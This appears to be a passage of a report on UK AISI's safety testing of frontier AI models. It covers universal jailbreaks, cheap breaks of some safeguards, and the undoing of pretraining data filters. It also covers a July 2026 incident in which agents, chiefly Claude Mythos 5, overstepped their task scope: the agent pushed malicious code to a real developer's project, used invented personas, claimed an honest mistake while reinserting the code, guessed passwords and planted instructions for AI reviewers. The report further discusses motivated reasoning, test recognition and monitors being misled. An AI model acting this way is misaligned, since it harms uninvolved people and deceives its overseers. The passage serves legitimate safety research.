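AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For these systems, a helpful-only score was therefore a reasonable guide to what a successful attacker could get.

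Protection varied widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI also often found it much easier to break safeguards outside biological misuse, partly because companies build some filters for only one kind of misuse, and partly because subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

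AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the filter guarding it cannot interpret some inputs that the model can.

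The differences between companies persisted in 2026. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so one company's strong safeguards do little to prevent misuse if a rival's equally useful model is cheap to jailbreak.

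A model that resists one team's attacks can still be vulnerable to others. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI still sees value in safeguards that experts can eventually break. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable infrastructure.

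### Fixing what the testers find

AISI also uses its attacks to help companies fix their safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had done this with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections, including account bans, so that AISI could examine the others separately. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

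AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and further trained some of its classifiers. Some weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testers would have missed these if they had examined only the model and its filters.

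By the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. According to OpenAI, AISI thought these flags would probably have exposed a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. The time an expert spends finding an attack can therefore understate the protection if the test lets them keep trying after failed attempts without being banned.

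Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers had models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. They had design documents and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. They found several ways to disguise harmful content from the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

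Neither company published bypass times from before and after the fixes, and Anthropic did not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. That access helps testers find faults quickly, but it makes their times a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take. An attacker who can't see a filter's score has to guess how close each attempt came.

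Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

### Models that anyone can download

All these repairs work only if the company runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot patch the copies, filter what people type into them or ban anyone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, lists monitoring and access control as the two protections that developers apply at deployment. A developer that releases a model openly gives up both. Trained refusals remain, but AISI has found that basic techniques remove them easily. The Commons committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British AI policy.

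The time it takes to jailbreak an open-weight model is therefore a poor measure of how well it is protected. Testers need to know how hard it would be to undo the protection by training the model further, and a safeguard that makes this hard is called tamper-resistant. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify releasing a model openly.

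*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, while earlier defences had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues later estimated that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100.

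That estimate comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and elsewhere. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Developers usually release them openly. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins to see how much it cost to restore what the filtering had removed.

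Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly affected how well the models handled viral proteins. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved from the smallest size to the largest by only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins (confidence interval 13% to 60%), but by 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the shortfall came from a single family of viruses.

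Retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance, using between $47 and $79 of computing for the largest model. The same calculation gives roughly $15 for a model about a fifth of the size, so the cost rises with scale and might eventually become an obstacle. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, although most protein data is already public. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and tested how well the models handled viral proteins, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

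Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They found some support for controlling data. Removing some viral families from the training data mainly hurt performance on those families, which suggests that the models could not make up the loss by learning from other viruses. Withholding data can work only if attackers cannot get it elsewhere, so it offers more protection when the data is unpublished.

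## How far test results carry over to real-world risk

AISI declines to call any system safe and says that its tests are not comprehensive or a form of certification. This is partly because a test measures what a model does in AISI's setup, while risk depends on who has the model, what they want and what obstacles they face.

### The steps from a score to a risk

Inferring real-world risk from a test score requires showing that the score reflects what the model can do, that a real attacker could use that ability, and that the attack would get past the target's defences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Allowing for chance, this implies a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. But the filters were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result cannot show how a criminal with an ordinary account would fare against a defended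 company.

A test score can understate a model's ability if the token budget is small or the model refuses or deliberately underperforms. It can overstate that ability if the model cheats, because a scorer that checks only the final answer counts shortcuts as proper solutions. Suppose an agent finds the hidden text in 60 of 100 tasks, but the transcripts show that it took a forbidden shortcut in 15 of them. Its score without those 15 is 45, but its ability lies somewhere between 45 and 60, because it might have solved some of them properly if the shortcut had been closed. The shortcut can also be evidence of hacking skill if the agent broke into the computer running the test, even against the rules, but not if it copied the answer from a badly hidden file.

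AISI's uplift study of virus protocols is better evidence than an exam score of how useful a model is to a real person, but it covers only the written plan. Someone would still have to get the materials, carry out the work in a laboratory and avoid attention.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued in 2024 that testing a model by itself leaves out too much, because its safety depends on the setting in which people use it. The institute said evaluators should assess systems in those settings. A model that is harmless as a writing aid might be dangerous as a source of medical advice, but its laboratory score would be the same for both uses.

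AISI still has reasons to start with the model. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that AISI gives agents internet access and switches off some filters to find the most a model can do, including for someone planning a cyber-attack. This gives a rough upper estimate, which still holds if the safeguards fail. Risk models and uplift studies then add back some of the context by specifying an attacker and measuring what that person gains. This works fairly well for weapons and cyber-attacks, where AISI can describe the attacker in advance. It helps much less with harms that depend on the setting, such as bad advice to a patient, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection still applies to those.

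### The July 2026 incident

Testing under permissive conditions also proved risky. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It isolated the agents from its other systems but let them use the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test machines through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. When they went through the records, they found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run.

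In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the simulated network took software from an open-source project, which in fact belonged to a developer with no connection to the test. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and invented several people to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the code, and the agent kept going until it ran out of tokens.

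Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. In six of them, according to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for any AI system that might review its code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

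AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Tests on a simulated network rarely provide evidence about outside defences. The evidence here is mixed, since the defences held, but only because somebody read the code carefully.

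No agent had broken out of its sandbox either, because AISI had allowed the internet access. By contrast, Anthropic had four incidents of its own in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them.

AISI's setup contributed to the behaviour. Some of the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent could not finish without breaking a rule. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. (These 10 are a different set from the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions.) AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Neither fault fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and attacked outsiders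 anyway.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would be roughly 11% to 35%. They were not independent, because an agent that finds a ready-made account with instructions for using it is more likely to misbehave than one that has to start from nothing. The nine runs therefore contain less information than nine separate decisions would, and the real uncertainty is wider than that interval. The published counts are not enough to calculate how much wider.

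The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared the remaining 44 runs, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved a third of the time would still have about a 3% chance of getting through nine runs without incident.

The 21% is a rate for one hard task with the filters off, and AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. That caution is fair for ordinary users, but some organisations have something close to the tested version of Mythos 5. Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that it ships without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. For those organisations, a test with the classifiers off matches the deployed system fairly well.

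### Whether the model thought its targets were real

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had made them up for the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident looks like a factual mistake, and clearer instructions might prevent a similar one. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, discussed their findings and published separately on 23 October.

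Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary, so AISI's researchers could edit a summary to change the information the model was working from. For the *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then had the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

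With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. When the researchers then added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should also produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability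 doesn't explain them. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though it has little direct evidence about the training.

Warnings seem to work much better before a model has committed to a plan. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's attempts to reproduce it. The rate fell to 13% when researchers inserted remarks about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when it received further information that the developers were real. This fits AISI's result, because AISI added its statements when the model had already settled on the attack and was about to submit the code.

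In July, Anthropic had accepted the simulation explanation for three of its own incidents, but in its September assessment it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the work that had led up to it. These copies were much more likely to read the evidence as coming from a real system.

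These findings make it less likely that Mythos 5 simply misunderstood, but they don't establish what it "believed", if that word applies. Both teams relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and AISI acknowledges that it has no clear way to verify either.

### Better training or recognition of a test

AISI ran eight models through its 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one model. Each scenario opened with a record of failed attempts to break into the permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

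| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
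| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back mainly by obstacles may attack when the obstacles are lower, or when its successor is better at getting round them. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model often ran out of room for its reasoning before the scenario ended.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic found the same in its replications. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the attack in 0% to 13% of attempts, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test.

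Anthropic reported in its September assessment that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. It also looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single one.

AISI's doubts come from the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Recognition of tests is also rising in Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures for how often a model internally treated an audit as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how recognition changes what the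 model does.

A rough calculation suggests that test recognition explains only part of the drop in attacks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of scenarios, but never attacked when it recognised a test. If it recognised 35% of tests, as it did in Anthropic's audits, it would attack in 39% of scenarios (65% of 60%). AISI observed attacks in 0.3%. For recognition alone to explain that rate, the model would have had to recognise nearly all of AISI's scenarios as tests. It may have recognised more of them than of Anthropic's audits, so the calculation is far from proof, but it makes some real improvement likely.

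Models can also notice that their surroundings are simulated without realising that anyone is testing their conduct. This may push the results the other way, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and every other model in fewer than 10%.

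AISI advises against discarding a model's misconduct because the model had called its environment fake, since Mythos 5 said much the same in July about people who were real. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation while doing real work, in 0.76% of a sample of its internal traffic. To judge such misconduct, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave there as it did in the test. A situation like the July incident plainly could arise in real use, at least for agents doing security work with internet access.

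Biased reasoning can mislead software monitors as well as human readers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. It found that they would have missed Mythos 5's attack in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. In December 2026, AISI reported more generally that models are becoming harder to monitor.

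### Safer tests and lost realism

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, then resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, where previously cyber tests on the ranges allowed it by default. AISI also planned finer controls over what an agent can reach.
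- Monitoring runs during a test and can flag or block an action as it happens. In July, the alarm had come from general network monitoring after the agents had been active for days.
- Staff design each test on the assumption that the agent may exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution works.

AISI has also been looking for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time of iTnews' report. It has given METR the transcripts from the incident for independent review.

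In October AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is sensible, but cutting off internet access to achieve it makes the tests less like real attacks. A human attacker can download a new tool, look up a weakness published yesterday or ask a stranger for help. An agent without internet access can do none of this, so its score may understate what it could do for a real attacker. Testers can partly make up for this by supplying common tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. It is also harder to compare new results with those from ranges where agents had open access, because a lower score might reflect the missing connection.

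To test how a model behaves toward outsiders, AISI can simulate the internet instead. The simulation has to be convincing, but GPT-6 Astra identified it as a possible simulation so often that AISI left the model out of its main results on the July incident. AISI is now trying to make its simulations more realistic.
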